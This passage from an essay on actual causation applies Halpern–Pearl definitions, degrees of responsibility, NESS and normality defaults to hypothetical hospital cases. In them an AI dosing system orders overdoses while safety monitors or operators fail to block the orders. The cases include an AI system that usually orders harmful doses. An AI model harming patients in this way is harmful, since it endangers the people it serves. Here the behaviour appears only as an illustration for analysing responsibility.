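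The 2005 version gives the same verdicts in a different way. To show that the first order is a cause, let W contain R and set it to 0, so that the second system isn't ready. Then A = 0 gives D = 0, which satisfies AC2(a), and A = 1 gives D = 1 whatever R and B are, which satisfies AC2(b). The same method doesn't show that the second system is a cause. If W contains A and we set it to 0, the injury depends on R, so AC2(a) holds. But AC2(b) fails, because it requires D = 1 when R = 1, A = 0 and B has its actual value of 0, and those values give D = max(0, 0) = 0.

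These verdicts depend on including B in the model. Halpern makes the same point with a story in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. The two children have identical roles in a model containing only the throws and the bottle, so he adds variables for whose rock hits. In the dosing case, leaving out B and writing D = max(A, R) would make the two systems symmetrical. The standby system would then be part of a cause on the modified definition, and a cause on the 2005 version, although it did nothing. Adding B creates a new path of influence from A through B to D, the kind of addition that Halpern and Hitchcock expected to change verdicts.

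### Two silent monitors

Now suppose there is one AI system and two monitors, either of which could have blocked the order:

D = A × (1 − M₁) × (1 − M₂)

Both were silent, so M₁ = 0, M₂ = 0 and D = 1. This is the equation for n possible blockers with n = 2, so the order and the two silences are each but-for causes. AC2 holds for each of them with W empty, so every version of the definition counts all three as causes. The two silences together are not a further cause, because AC3 excludes a pair when one member is enough.

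The hospital needed only one of the two monitors to work, so the harm required both to fail. If either monitor had blocked the order, the patient would have been fine. Neither vendor can therefore say that the other monitor's failure made its own irrelevant. This differs from overdetermination, in which each factor is enough to cause the harm without the other.

Neither silence would be a but-for cause any longer if the hospital staff, tired of false alarms, set the pump to stop only when both monitors send a block. The equation would become D = A × (1 − M₁ × M₂). With both monitors silent, setting M₁ to 1 gives D = 1 × (1 − 1 × 0) = 1, and the same is true for M₂. The software and the two silences are the same as before, so the different result comes only from the hospital's settings.

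### An alert the operator would have ignored

The same equation describes a more common arrangement, in which a monitor alerts a human operator who can stop the pump. Let M be 1 if the monitor sends an alert about the order, and let O be 1 if the operator would act on an alert that reached her. Then

D = A × (1 − M × O)

Suppose the monitor sent no alert, and the operator had muted her alerts and would have ignored one, so M = 0, O = 0 and D = 1. In this case, only the order is a but-for cause. The monitor's vendor can truthfully say that an alert would have changed nothing, since D = 1 × (1 − 1 × 0) = 1. The operator can also truthfully say that she had no alert to act on, so even if she had been attentive, D = 1 × (1 − 0 × 1) = 1.

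On the modified definition, M = 0 satisfies AC1 but not AC2. If we set M to 1, the injury still happens no matter which of the other variables, A = 1 and O = 0, we hold fixed. O = 0 fails in the same way. But setting M and O to 1 together gives D = 1 × (1 − 1 × 1) = 0, so the pair satisfies AC2 with W empty. It also satisfies AC3, because neither omission satisfies AC2 alone. The cause is therefore the pair, and each omission is part of it.

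Under the 2005 version, each omission is a cause. For M = 0, W contains O, which is set to 1 although its actual value was 0. Setting M to 1 then gives D = 0, which satisfies AC2(a). Setting M back to 0 gives D = 1 whether O is 1 or 0, which satisfies AC2(b). The argument for O = 0 is the same with M and O swapped.

The modified definition is more informative than the 2005 version, although the difference may look merely verbal. It distinguishes a case where either of two monitors could have saved the patient alone from one where an alert and an operator could have done so only together. Under the 2005 version, each counts as a cause in both cases. Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the earlier versions, and he suggests that parts of causes often correspond to what people ordinarily call causes. When lightning and an arsonist's match each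 suffice for a forest fire, he sees merit both in calling each one a cause and in calling each one part of a cause.

The theorem also holds in only one direction. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and company B dumps 60, when 80 would have been enough to kill the fish. Under the modified definition, A's dumping is a cause and B's isn't even part of one. Under the 2005 definition, whether B's dumping is a cause depends on how much A could have dumped. It isn't a cause if A could only have dumped 0 or 100 kilograms, but it is if A could also have dumped 50, because with A at 50 the fish die only if B pollutes. It seems odd that an amount nobody dumped should affect what counts as killing the fish, though Halpern notes that B typically counts as a contributing cause in law.

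### The brakes the driver never pressed

Lawyers know the unsent alert as a puzzle about brakes, based on *Saunders System v. Adams* (Supreme Court of Alabama, 1928). A firm rented a car to Bertie Green, who hit Adams with it, and Adams sued the firm for renting out a car with defective brakes. The evidence about the brakes conflicted. There was also evidence that Green drove fast over a crowded crossing and never tried to brake, and that this, rather than any defect, caused the injury. The Supreme Court reversed and remanded the case because the trial judge had refused to give two jury instructions about that possibility, and the firm was entitled to them. The puzzle supposes that the brakes were defective and that Green never pressed them, although the court did not find that either was true.

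Let F be 1 if the brakes work, P be 1 if the driver presses them, and H be 1 if the car hits the pedestrian. Taking the speed of the car as given,

H = 1 − F × P

This is the unsent-alert equation with A = 1. Neither omission is a but-for cause, but each is part of a cause under the modified definition and a cause under the 2005 version. The firm can argue that nobody pressed the brakes, and the driver can argue that pressing them would have done nothing, so this model gives no reason to clear the firm while blaming the driver.

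A slightly richer model supports the firm. Suppose the defect was a worn cable that would have snapped under pressure, and let K be 1 if it snaps:

K = P × (1 − F)

H = max(1 − P, K)

Nobody pressed the brakes, so K was 0. If we hold K at 0 and set P to 1, H = max(0, 0) = 0, so the driver's failure to brake is a cause by itself. If we set F to 1, H = max(1, 0) = 1, and holding K or P at its actual value makes no difference, so the defect is not a cause by itself. AC3 also stops it from being part of a cause. The equations are the same as those for the two AI systems, with the failure to brake in place of the first order and the defect in place of the standby system. The defect was a backup that never took effect, so on this model the court was right to treat the driver's conduct as something that could clear the firm.

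Halpern finds a similar switch in the forest fire example. Adding a variable for whether the match starts the fire in the absence of lightning makes the lightning the only cause. He calls this a feature of the definition, because the choice of variables reflects which details of how the fire started matter to us.

The operator might try the same defence by defining G as 1 if an alert arrives and she ignores it, so that G = M × (1 − O) and D = A × max(1 − M, G). Holding G at 0 and setting M to 1 gives D = 0, which makes the monitor's silence a cause by itself and clears her. But the vendor could define N as 1 if an attentive operator gets no alert, so that N = O × (1 − M) and D = A × max(1 − O, N). Holding N at 0 and setting O to 1 gives D = 0, which makes the operator's inattention a cause by itself and clears the monitor.

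Both models make the injury depend on A, M and O in the same way as the original equation. Halpern and Hitchcock's advice to keep variables logically independent gives a reason to reject both, because an operator can't ignore an alert that never arrived, and an inattentive operator can't be an attentive operator who got no alert. A variable for the cable snapping doesn't have this problem, since the cable could snap without anyone touching the pedal. So there is a decent case for treating the brakes as preemption, at least if the defect was of this kind, and a weaker one for treating the unsent alert that way.

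### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number. If X = x isn't a cause of the outcome, its degree of responsibility is 0. If it is, the degree is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of variables in W whose values must change before the outcome depends on X. Variables that W merely holds at their actual values don't count. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters have to switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six winning votes is already decisive and has degree 1.

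The degrees use the original version of the definition, on which causes are always single variables. The results for the cases so far are:

| Case | Factor | But-for cause? | Modified definition | 2005 version | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second system standing by | First order | no | cause | cause | 1 |
| | Second system's readiness | no | neither | not a cause | 0 |
| Two silent monitors | Order | yes | cause | cause | 1 |
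| | Each silence | yes | cause | cause | 1 |
| Unsent alert | Order | yes | cause | cause | 1 |
| | No alert sent | no | part of a cause | cause | 1/2 |
| | Operator would ignore it | no | part of a cause | cause | 1/2 |
| Brakes, no cable variable | Not repairing | no | part of a cause | cause | 1/2 |
| | Not pressing | no | part of a cause | cause | 1/2 |
| Brakes, with cable variable | Not repairing | no | neither | not a cause | 0 |
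| | Not pressing | no | cause | cause | 1 |

For the unsent alert, O has to change from 0 to 1 before the injury depends on M, so k = 1 and the degree is 1/2. For the first order in the standby case, k = 0, because B stays at its actual value of 0.

Chockler and Halpern have a reservation about that last result, because the corresponding witness in the rock-throwing story has Billy throw and miss, although his aim is perfect in the story. Here the witness has a second system that is ready to send the order and has every reason to, but doesn't. If we rule out such events, we have to change R instead. Then k = 1, and the first order's degree falls to 1/2.

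The degrees of responsibility in a case need not add up to 1. They total 3 for the two silent monitors (counting the order), 2 for the unsent alert, and only 1/2 for the standby case if we rule out the odd witness. Each degree measures how far the outcome was from depending on one factor, and the factors do not divide a fixed amount of responsibility. Du and Chen (2026), whose software grades AI agents in a similar way, warn in *Audita* that these degrees are not shares of the outcome.

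Dividing each degree by the total would give shares, but the order's share would then depend on how many monitors stayed silent. With n silent monitors, each able to block the order alone, the order's share would be 1/(n + 1). A hospital could therefore reduce the AI system's share of the injury by adding monitors that also stayed silent, even though the injury would depend on the order as much as before.

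Redundant monitors also have a lower degree of responsibility for success than for failure. Suppose both monitors block the order, so M₁ = 1, M₂ = 1 and D = 0. The patient's safety depends on the first monitor only if we change the second to 0, so each has degree 1/2 for keeping him safe. When both are silent, each has degree 1 for the injury. This is reasonable, because redundancy is meant to ensure that no single component is critical to success. For this reason, Chockler and Halpern suggest using the degree of responsibility to measure fault tolerance.

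The degree of responsibility can also depend on luck, which is one reason to keep it separate from blame. Suppose the operator who muted her alerts knew that an overdose was coming and thought the monitor had a 90% chance of sending an alert. Her inattention would have degree 1 if the monitor sent one and 1/2 if it didn't, so her degree of blame is the expected value, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.95. Her responsibility was only 1/2 because the monitor failed that night, which was not her doing.

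### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Legal scholars have a rival test called NESS, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that actually held and were together enough for the outcome. Hart and Honoré originally described the test, and Richard Wright developed it further. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, calls it perhaps the best worked-out approach to causation in the legal literature.

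The order (A = 1) and the unsent alert (M = 0) are together enough for the injury, since D = 1 × (1 − 0 × O) = 1 whatever the operator would have done. The order alone isn't enough, because an alert and an attentive operator would have prevented the injury. Under NESS, the unsent alert is therefore a cause in its own right, and so is the operator's inattention, by the same argument with O in place of M. The modified definition makes each omission only part of a cause. Halpern's formal version of NESS can't give that result, because its causes are always single conditions.

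Under the NESS test, both omissions are causes in the first brakes model. Given the car's speed, defective brakes were enough for the collision whether or not anyone pressed them, so the firm can't avoid responsibility by blaming the driver.

Halpern says the NESS test never clearly defines "sufficient". In the standby example, R = 1 guarantees the injury, because if the first system doesn't send the order, the second will. If sufficiency requires only a guarantee, the second system's readiness is a cause even though that system sent nothing. Halpern offers a definition of sufficiency that borrows from the Halpern–Pearl definition, including the idea that the guarantee should still hold when other variables take their actual values. With B held at 0, R = 1 no longer guarantees the injury, so the standby system's readiness isn't a cause. The same requirement clears the firm if the model includes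 the cable, because a defective brake whose cable never snaps isn't enough for a collision. So even on the NESS test, the answer about the firm seems to depend on whether the cable is in the model.

*Actual Causation* (Andreas and Günther, 2022) gives a similar but more exact definition. We first remove information about what happened until the model leaves open whether the outcome occurs. We then add the candidate cause and check whether the outcome follows, and whether it still follows after we set any of the variables to their actual values. For the unsent alert, we can keep A = 1 and remove the rest. Adding M = 0 then makes D = 1 whatever O is, so the monitor's silence is a cause by itself. The standby system is not a cause, because it no longer guarantees the outcome once B is set to 0. The paper's final definition adds a further condition to deal with certain switches. Like the 2005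 version, it still counts each omission in the alert case as a full cause.

It makes little practical difference to a hospital deciding what to repair whether the two omissions are called causes or parts of one cause. All the definitions use equations that show that neither repairing only the monitor nor retraining only the operator would have saved the patient. The wording could matter much more in a lawsuit against the monitor's vendor alone.

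### When the equations are not enough

Some cases have the same equations as the unsent alert but seem to call for a different verdict. One example uses the original dosing model, D = A × (1 − M), on a night when the AI system orders the correct dose and the monitor is ready to block an overdose, so A = 0, M = 1 and D = 0. Did the monitor keep the patient safe?

Setting M to 0 leaves D at 0, so the monitor's readiness is not a but-for cause of the patient's safety. The 2005 version counts it as a cause, because the patient's safety would depend on it if the AI system had ordered the overdose. Under the modified definition, the cause has two parts, the correct order and the monitor's readiness. Halpern discusses a bodyguard who puts an antidote in coffee that an assassin has decided not to poison. Halpern expects most people to deny that the antidote caused the victim's survival, and they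 would presumably say the same about the idle monitor.

Yet this case has the same structure as the unsent alert. Here, either the correct order or the ready monitor is enough to keep the patient safe. In the unsent alert case, once the AI system has ordered the overdose, either the missing alert or the inattentive operator is enough for the patient to be harmed. Many people would probably consider both the vendor and the operator at fault, but give the idle monitor no credit.

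Holding variables at their actual values can also mislead. Suppose a hospital tests its monitor by sending a tenfold order to a real pump, but only when the monitor is on. Let T be 1 if the test order goes out, so that T = M and D = T × (1 − M). The monitor is on, so the test order goes out and the monitor blocks it. If we hold T at 1 and set M to 0, the patient gets the overdose, so every version of the definition counts the monitor as a cause of his safety. But the patient was in danger only because the monitor was on. Halpern gives a parallel example in which the assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good.

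Holding B fixed gave the right answer in the standby case, but holding T fixed gives the wrong one here, even though both witnesses break one of the model's equations. Halpern argues from cases with matching equations that causation must depend on more than the structural equations, and proposes adding a ranking of how normal different courses of events are.

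## How default and deviant values change the verdict

The unneeded antidote is an example of what Halpern and Hitchcock call the problem of isomorphism, where cases with the same equations and values seem to have different causes. They compare the antidote with a forest fire that has two sufficient causes, lightning and an arsonist's match. If the assassin's holding back counts as 1, the cases match line by line:

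| | Forest fire | Coffee |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | lightning strikes | the assassin adds no poison |
| Y = 1 | the arsonist drops a match | the bodyguard adds an antidote |
| Z = 1 | the forest burns | the victim survives |
| Equation | Z = max(X, Y) | Z = max(X, Y) |

On the 2005 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, the match is a cause of the fire because the fire would depend on it if there were no lightning. By the same reasoning, the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival, which would depend on it if the coffee were poisoned. Most people accept only the verdict about the match. No definition that uses only the equations and the actual values can distinguish the match case from the antidote case, which philosophers call bogus prevention.

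One difference is that lightning and arson depart from the ordinary course of events, whereas leaving poison out of coffee doesn't. Halpern's ranking draws on an observation by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller that when people imagine an event turning out differently, they tend to change its exceptional features rather than its routine ones. Suppose someone leaves work at 5:30 as usual but gets home at 6:10 instead of 6:00 because of unusually bad traffic. People blame the traffic, although leaving at 5:20 would also have got him home on time.

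### Ranking courses of events

In Halpern and Hitchcock's version, a "world" gives one value to each endogenous variable, whether or not the values obey the equations. A normality ordering then ranks the worlds. For two worlds s and s′:

- s ⪰ s′ means that s is at least as normal as s′
- s ≻ s′ means that s is strictly more normal
- s ≡ s′ means that they are equally normal

Some pairs may be incomparable, which means that the modeller isn't prepared to call either world more normal or to call them equal.

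The ordering adds one requirement to the definition of causation, that the witness in AC2 be at least as normal as the actual world. Halpern considered requiring it to be strictly *more* normal but decided this was too strong. Under the stricter requirement, nobody's vote would be a cause of a 6–5 victory if every way of voting were equally normal.

Ranking worlds one by one would be laborious, since even the dosing model's three variables give eight worlds and 40,320 strict orders. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2012) instead derives the ordering from default values. In the dosing model, the modeller states defaults for A and M. D has its default value whenever it obeys its equation, unless the modeller says otherwise. One world is more normal than another if some variable has its default value only in the first and no variable has its default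 value only in the second. If each world has a default value that the other lacks, the two are incomparable unless the modeller has said which departures are worse.

Suppose that people don't normally put either poison or antidote in coffee. In the actual world, the poison variable has its default value and the antidote variable has a deviant one. In the witness, the coffee contains poison and no antidote, so the poison variable is deviant and the antidote variable is default. The two worlds are therefore incomparable in normality, and the antidote isn't a cause of the victim's survival. The assassin's restraint isn't a cause either, because it has the same witness. Halpern and Hitchcock don't find this especially counterintuitive. In the forest example, the witness has neither lightning nor a match, so it is more normal than the actual world, and both the lightning and the match remain causes.

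Incomparability matters here. Halpern's first proposal gave each world a number, higher for less normal worlds. In his sample ranking, a cup with neither substance gets 0, a cup with one gets 1, and a cup with both gets 2. He concluded that the antidote was not a cause, but these numbers put the actual world and the witness both at 1, and a tie satisfies his rule, so the antidote would count as a cause. To avoid this, he would have to rank poison without antidote as less normal than antidote without poison, which he and Hitchcock later thought didn't seem so natural.

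The ordering also distinguishes the idle monitor from the unsent alert. The defaults are a correct dose, a working monitor and an attentive operator. When the AI system orders the correct dose and the monitor is working, every variable has its default value. The witness, an overdose with the monitor off, is less normal than what happened, so the monitor doesn't count as a cause of the patient's safety. In the case of the unsent alert, the witness is a world in which the monitor sends the alert and the operator acts on it. This world is more normal than what happened, so both omissions still count as causes.

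### Four rankings for the silent monitor

Halpern and Hitchcock's analysis of the unwatered flowers applies directly to D = A × (1 − M). If we write worlds as (A, M, D), the actual world is (1, 0, 1). The witness for the order is (0, 0, 0), where the dose is correct and the monitor is still silent. The witness for the monitor's silence is (1, 1, 0), where the monitor blocks the overdose.

| Position on omissions | Ranking | The monitor's silence |
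|---|---|---|
| Never causes (Beebee, Moore) | (0, 0, 0) ≻ (1, 0, 1) ≻ (1, 1, 0) | not a cause |
| Secondary status (Dowe, Hall) | (0, 0, 0) ≻ (1, 1, 0) ⪰ (1, 0, 1) | a lesser cause |
| Genuine causes (Lewis, Schaffer) | (0, 0, 0) ≡ (1, 1, 0) ≻ (1, 0, 1) | an equal cause |
| Depends on norms (McGrath) | (1, 1, 0) ⪰ (1, 0, 1) only if the monitor was supposed to block | a cause only if it was |

The default for A is 0 throughout, so the order is always a cause. In the top row, the default for M is also 0, so blocking the overdose would be abnormal and the witness for the monitor's silence fails the requirement. The modeller can get the second row by treating blocking and silence as equally normal. The witness then meets the requirement, but the order has a more normal witness and is therefore the better cause.

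For the third row, the default for M is 1, and the modeller must also stipulate that an overdose and a silent monitor are equally serious departures. Otherwise, the two witnesses are incomparable, and neither cause is better than the other.

These rankings reproduce each philosopher's verdict but not always the reasoning behind it. Beebee denies that the monitor's silence is a cause because she thinks there is no such event, and she would presumably still deny it if blocking were completely normal. The top row also requires distinguishing acting from not acting, which is hard when a monitor can be designed either to block actions or to approve them.

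McGrath's position allows different defaults for the monitor and the pharmacist on another ward. Halpern works this out for the hospital where Billy's assigned doctor forgets his medicine and 99 others could have given it. The ranks are:

- 0 if no doctor is assigned to Billy and none treats him
- 1 if one doctor is assigned and treats him
- 2 if one doctor is assigned and nobody treats him
- 3 if one doctor is assigned and a different one treats him

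The actual world has rank 2. The witness for the assigned doctor's omission has rank 1, so her omission is a cause. The witness for any other doctor's omission has rank 3, which is too abnormal. If a hundred monitoring programs replaced the doctors, with the same ranks, only the omission by the program that the hospital assigned to the pump would count as a cause.

### Better and worse causes

A candidate cause may have several witnesses, and Halpern and Hitchcock grade it by the most normal one. They expect people to be more willing to call a candidate a cause when its grade is higher than those of the other candidates. On this view, "the" cause of an injury is the candidate with the highest grade.

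The requirement on witnesses can also rule out a but-for cause. A fire needs a lit match and oxygen. A world with oxygen and no match is normal, but a world with a match and no oxygen is less normal than the actual one, so the oxygen isn't a cause. Oxygen would be a cause in a laboratory chamber that normally contains none. This is close to how Hart and Honoré distinguished causes from mere conditions. They thought, as Halpern and Hitchcock report, that it made sense to say oxygen caused a fire only if there was some reason to regard its presence as abnormal.

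A cause's grade can change because of what someone else did. In an example that Halpern and Hitchcock take from the law, Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. They treat Bob's failure to notice the petrol as less abnormal than Anne's negligence, and malice as more abnormal. If Bob was careless, the world without Anne's negligence is more normal than the world without his carelessness, so her negligence is the better cause. If he meant to start a fire, his malice is the better cause, even though Anne did the same thing. Similarly, the grade of an AI system's order could fall if it emerged that someone had switched off the monitor out of spite.

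Earlier events in a causal chain also get lower grades if each step needs unusual conditions. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a match that ignites some rum, which burns a ship, which costs an insurer a fortune, after which one of its executives kills himself. The insurer's loss leads to the suicide only if the executive is unstable. For the match to lead to it, there must also be rum nearby, something else flammable near the rum, and an insurance policy on the ship. The best witness for the match has to include all these conditions, so it is less normal than the best witness for the loss.

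### An AI system that usually gets the dose wrong

The rankings so far assume that an AI system normally orders the correct dose. Suppose instead that a hospital connects its pumps to a system that ordered overdoses in most test runs. If "normal" means "frequent", the default for A is now 1.

The result depends slightly on how we read M. If M = 1 means that the monitor is ready to block any overdose, its default is 1 whatever the AI system orders. If M = 1 means that a block signal actually reaches the pump, its default is to match A, because a working monitor blocks overdoses and lets correct doses through. D obeys its equation in every world below, so only A and M matter:

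| World (A, M, D) | A | M, if its default is 1 | M, if its default is to match A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1), what happened | default | deviant | deviant |
| (0, 0, 0), witness for the order | deviant | deviant | default |
| (1, 1, 0), witness for the silence | default | default | default |

If the default for M is 1, the witness for the order is strictly less normal than the actual world, because A is deviant and M is no more normal than it actually was. If the default for M is to match A, the two are incomparable, because each has a deviant value where the other has a default one. In both cases the witness isn't at least as normal as the actual world, so the overdose order is no longer a cause of the injury. The witness for the monitor's silence has only default values, so the silence is the only remaining cause.

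This is hard to accept, because the order now has the same status as the oxygen in an ordinary fire only because the vendor sold a worse product. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a similar worry in a footnote, after the philosopher Jonathan Livengood asked them about a neighbour who agrees to water the flowers but is known to be unreliable. The worry is that she might count as causing less of the damage because nobody expects her to do it, and that people could escape responsibility by cultivating a reputation for negligence. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that she may be just as blameworthy, but that people may attribute less of the causation to her and some of it to the homeowner who picked her.

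Their hunch is a reason to add the hospital's decision to the model. Let C be 1 if the hospital connects the system to its pumps and 0 if it leaves the ordering to doctors, who get the dose right. Then A = C. The default for M is 1, and the default for C is 0 because hospitals don't normally connect systems like this. In the world where the hospital doesn't connect the system, C has its default value, A follows its equation and M is as deviant as it actually was. That world is more normal than the actual one, so the decision to connect the system is a cause of the injury.

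The order also becomes a cause again, at least on the 2005 version of the definition, which Halpern and Hitchcock use. That version lets us change C to 0 when we test A, so the order has the same witness as the decision. On the modified definition, C stays at 1, so a correct dose from this system would be a further departure from normality, and the order is still not a cause.

The problem comes partly from the choice of default. A system that usually orders overdoses still breaks its specification each time, so a modeller who uses the specification sets the default for A to 0, and the order counts as a cause again. Halpern and Hitchcock stress that people can defend and criticise defaults on rational grounds. It would be reasonable to reject a default that keeps a product's failures from counting as causes just because they are frequent.

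But the method also contributes, because it lets a bad default remove a but-for cause instead of just lowering its grade. Gallow's *A Model-Invariant Theory of Singular Causation* uses defaults more sparingly. Roughly, it requires only that the other variables we hold fixed during the test have values at least as default as their actual ones. Testing the overdose order doesn't require holding anything fixed, so it stays a cause however often the system misbehaves. Testing the antidote requires setting the poison variable to a deviant value, so the antidote still isn't a cause. However, this requirement doesn't distinguish the match from the oxygen, or the monitor from the pharmacist.

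### Where defaults come from

Halpern and Hitchcock leave the choice of defaults open, and "normal" has several meanings. They list moral obligations, social conventions, what is typical of a kind of thing, and statistics. Machines also have norms of proper functioning, such as how a car engine is supposed to work. In the dosing case, defaults could come from at least five sources:

| Source | AI system | Monitor | Operator |
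|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | the orders it usually sends | how often it catches overdoses | how often she acts on alerts |
| Design specification | doses within the protocol | a block above a set limit | the hospital's written procedure |
| Legal duty | what the law requires of its vendor | what the law requires of its vendor | her professional duties |
| Promise | what the vendor told the hospital | a guaranteed detection rate | her agreement to cover the shift |
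| Undisturbed course of events | no order unless someone requests one | no signal | leaving the pump alone |

The last row comes from philosophers who prefer to keep human standards out of causation. A system's default could be its state at some starting time, or the way it develops if nothing disturbs it, as a moving body in Newtonian mechanics continues at constant velocity. This makes silence the monitor's default, even if its whole purpose is to send blocks.

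A specification can supply a default only if we can tell whether the system has met it without first knowing what caused the harm. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that a rule such as "don't cause problems" fails this test. "Never injure a patient" would fail too, because we can't say whether the AI system broke that rule until we have decided whether it caused the injury. A rule such as "never order more than the maximum dose on the label" would pass.

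The sources of a default can easily conflict. Suppose the monitor did send an alert about the overdose, and the operator dismissed it. The hospital's procedure requires her to check every alert, but nearly all are false alarms, and she and her colleagues dismiss almost every one. Her failure to check it is a but-for cause of the injury. If the default comes from the procedure, the witness in which she checks the alert is more normal than what happened, so her omission is a cause. If the default comes from frequency, that witness is less normal, so her omission isn't a cause.

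A modeller might accept both standards and refuse to rank them. Halpern and Hitchcock allow for incomparable worlds partly because different kinds of normality may be involved. But an incomparable witness fails their requirement, so leaving the conflict unresolved clears the operator. It is odd that refusing to choose has the same effect on the operator as choosing frequency.

In a dispute, someone would have to argue for one of the standards, and Halpern and Hitchcock think lawyers would do this one variable at a time. In their example, a prosecutor argues that nobody could have foreseen the lightning, that a statute forbade lighting fires at that time of year, and that a lit match in a dry forest can be expected to start a fire. The patient's lawyer could argue similarly from the vendor's specification, the hospital's procedure and the alert log.

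### Other ways to use defaults

Ned Hall used defaults in a theory of causation in 2007, before Halpern and Hitchcock ranked whole worlds. He proposed testing for dependence in a "reduction" of the actual situation, roughly a simpler situation where some variables return to their defaults. If the outcome depends on a candidate cause in the reduction, the candidate is a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock note that their grading would also work for Hall's theory, since the altered version of the reduced situation can serve as the witness.

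In Hitchcock's 2007 theory, dependence is enough for causation, roughly, if no variable on the way from cause to effect departs from its default unless an earlier one has. Normality has a larger role in Peter Menzies's theory, where it affects which claims about what would have happened are true. In Halpern and Hitchcock's theory it doesn't affect those claims, so changing a default never changes what would have happened if the monitor had blocked the order.

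In *Structural Equations and Beyond* (2013), Franz Huber objects that adding normality to the structural equations introduces a second, partly subjective ingredient, which is hard to reconcile with the apparent objectivity of causation. He prefers a single ranking that represents both normality and the information in the equations.

Halpern and Hitchcock reply that engineers can test an equation by intervening on the system, but no experiment can confirm a norm. They also give an example in which a department chair forbids professors to take pens from the office, and Professor Smith takes one anyway. The policy makes his act abnormal but doesn't affect what he does. The same would be true of an AI system that ignored a new dosing limit. The limit belongs in the defaults but not in the equation for the system's orders, and a single ranking couldn't represent both facts.

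### Whether defaults are needed

Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer argue in *Cause without Default* (2017) that causal models need better variables rather than defaults. Bogus prevention is a good example for their argument. In another footnote, Halpern and Hitchcock themselves describe an "arguably preferable" solution that doesn't use normality, which is to add a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison.

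The same approach works for the idle monitor. Let M be 1 if the monitor is ready, and let K be 1 if a block signal reaches the pump:

K = A × M

D = A × (1 − K)

On the quiet night, A = 0, M = 1, K = 0 and D = 0. The patient's safety depends on the monitor only if A is set to 1. The 2005 version then requires the patient to stay safe when M is 1 and K is held at its actual value of 0. This condition fails because D = 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, so the monitor isn't a cause. On the modified definition, holding K at 0 and setting A to 1 gives D = 1, so the correct order is a cause by itself and the monitor isn't part of a cause.

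The usual reply is that this solution needs a rule for when a model is missing a variable. Without one, a modeller can keep adding variables until the verdict looks right, much as the vendor and the operator could each clear themselves in the case of the unsent alert. Adding K is at least reasonable, because a faulty monitor could send a block signal when there was no overdose. But a similar variable wouldn't distinguish the match from the oxygen, or the monitor from the pharmacist. Blanchard and Schaffer attribute our preference for one factor over the other as the cause to general habits of thought, rather than to causation itself.

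*Causal Models and Default* (Nappo, 2016) argues that the orderings are unclear, predict conflicting intuitions where people's judgements are firm, and face counterexamples. It concludes that neither this theory nor any similar one based on structural equations can be a complete account of causation, although the models may still be useful for representing causal structure.

In bogus prevention, the verdict depends on an unclear default. Some readers told Halpern and Hitchcock that it is normal for an assassin to poison drinks, since that is what assassins do. If so, both variables have deviant values in the actual world, the witness is more normal, and the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival after all. Halpern and Hitchcock answer that poisoning is morally wrong and unusual from the victim's point of view. This is fair, but it requires choosing the victim's standard over the assassin's.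 The patient and the vendor could disagree in the same way about whether overdoses are normal for an AI system that usually orders them.

That system also illustrates Nappo's complaint about firm judgements. Its record and its specification give opposite defaults, so a modeller who accepts both should be unsure whether the overdose order caused the injury, yet few people would be unsure. A defender could reply that the specification outweighs the record in cases like this. But that claim needs independent support, because a framework that can reproduce all four positions on omissions predicts very little until its defaults are fixed.

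The most serious counterexample seems to be a monitor that works. Suppose the AI system orders an overdose and the monitor blocks it, so A = 1, M = 1 and D = 0. Without the block, the patient would have been injured. But if blocking is the default, the witness in which the monitor doesn't block the order is less normal than what happened, so the block doesn't count as a cause of the patient's safety.

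A referee raised the same problem with Halpern and Hitchcock, using the example of a dam that holds in abnormally heavy rain and saves a town. They replied that a break might not be abnormal in rain that heavy, even though this dam held. The same reasoning would treat a miss by the monitor as at least as normal as a block. The monitor would then get credit for its successes, but its silence on the night of the injury would be only a lesser cause, as in the second row of the rankings table.

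Halpern and Hitchcock think the wider disagreement is about what to count as causation. They and their opponents agree that there is an objective structure of dependence and that practical concerns influence which causes people mention. Lewis and Hall apply the word "cause" to everything in that structure and treat the choice of which causes to mention as a matter of conversation. Halpern and Hitchcock make this selection part of actual causation, citing an argument by Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe that the concept is useful because it identifies good targets for corrective action.

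The hospital risks different mistakes depending on whether its account of causation includes defaults. Without them, the overdose order counts as a cause however often the system misbehaves, but so does the pharmacist's failure to block it. Including defaults lets the hospital leave out the pharmacist, but a badly chosen default could also leave out the AI system.

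## From causing an outcome to causing harm

An action can cause a bad outcome without harming anyone. Suppose an operation can relieve a patient's disease for a while but can't cure it, and the operation goes as well as it could. The operation is then a cause of the patient being alive but still ill. Beckers and colleagues point out that it seems wrong to say the operation harmed him.

Omissions make this problem much more common. At almost any moment, most people could make some stranger better off, and the stranger misses out because they don't. If that were enough for harm, most people would be harming someone almost all the time. But some omissions do seem harmful, such as the monitor's failure to block the overdose, so a definition of harm can't exclude all omissions.

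The most widely accepted definition in philosophy is the counterfactual comparative account, on which an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. This is the but-for test applied to wellbeing, and it has the same problem with backup causes. If a second AI system would have sent the same overdose, the patient would have been no better off without the first order, so on this account the first order didn't harm him. The account also treats every failure to benefit someone as a harm. Ben Bradley called the notion of harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with more coherent ones.

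### Default utility

Beckers and colleagues keep the notion but add actual causation and a default utility. Each outcome o has a utility u(o), a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good the outcome is for the person. The default utility d is the level below which the person counts as harmed.

They also use a contrastive form of actual causation, which names the alternatives. X = x rather than X = x′ causes O = o rather than O = o′ if the outcome would have been o′ had X been x′ while some set of other variables, possibly empty, kept their actual values. (Conditions AC1 and AC3 still apply.) Then X = x harms a person if there are alternatives x′ and o′ such that:

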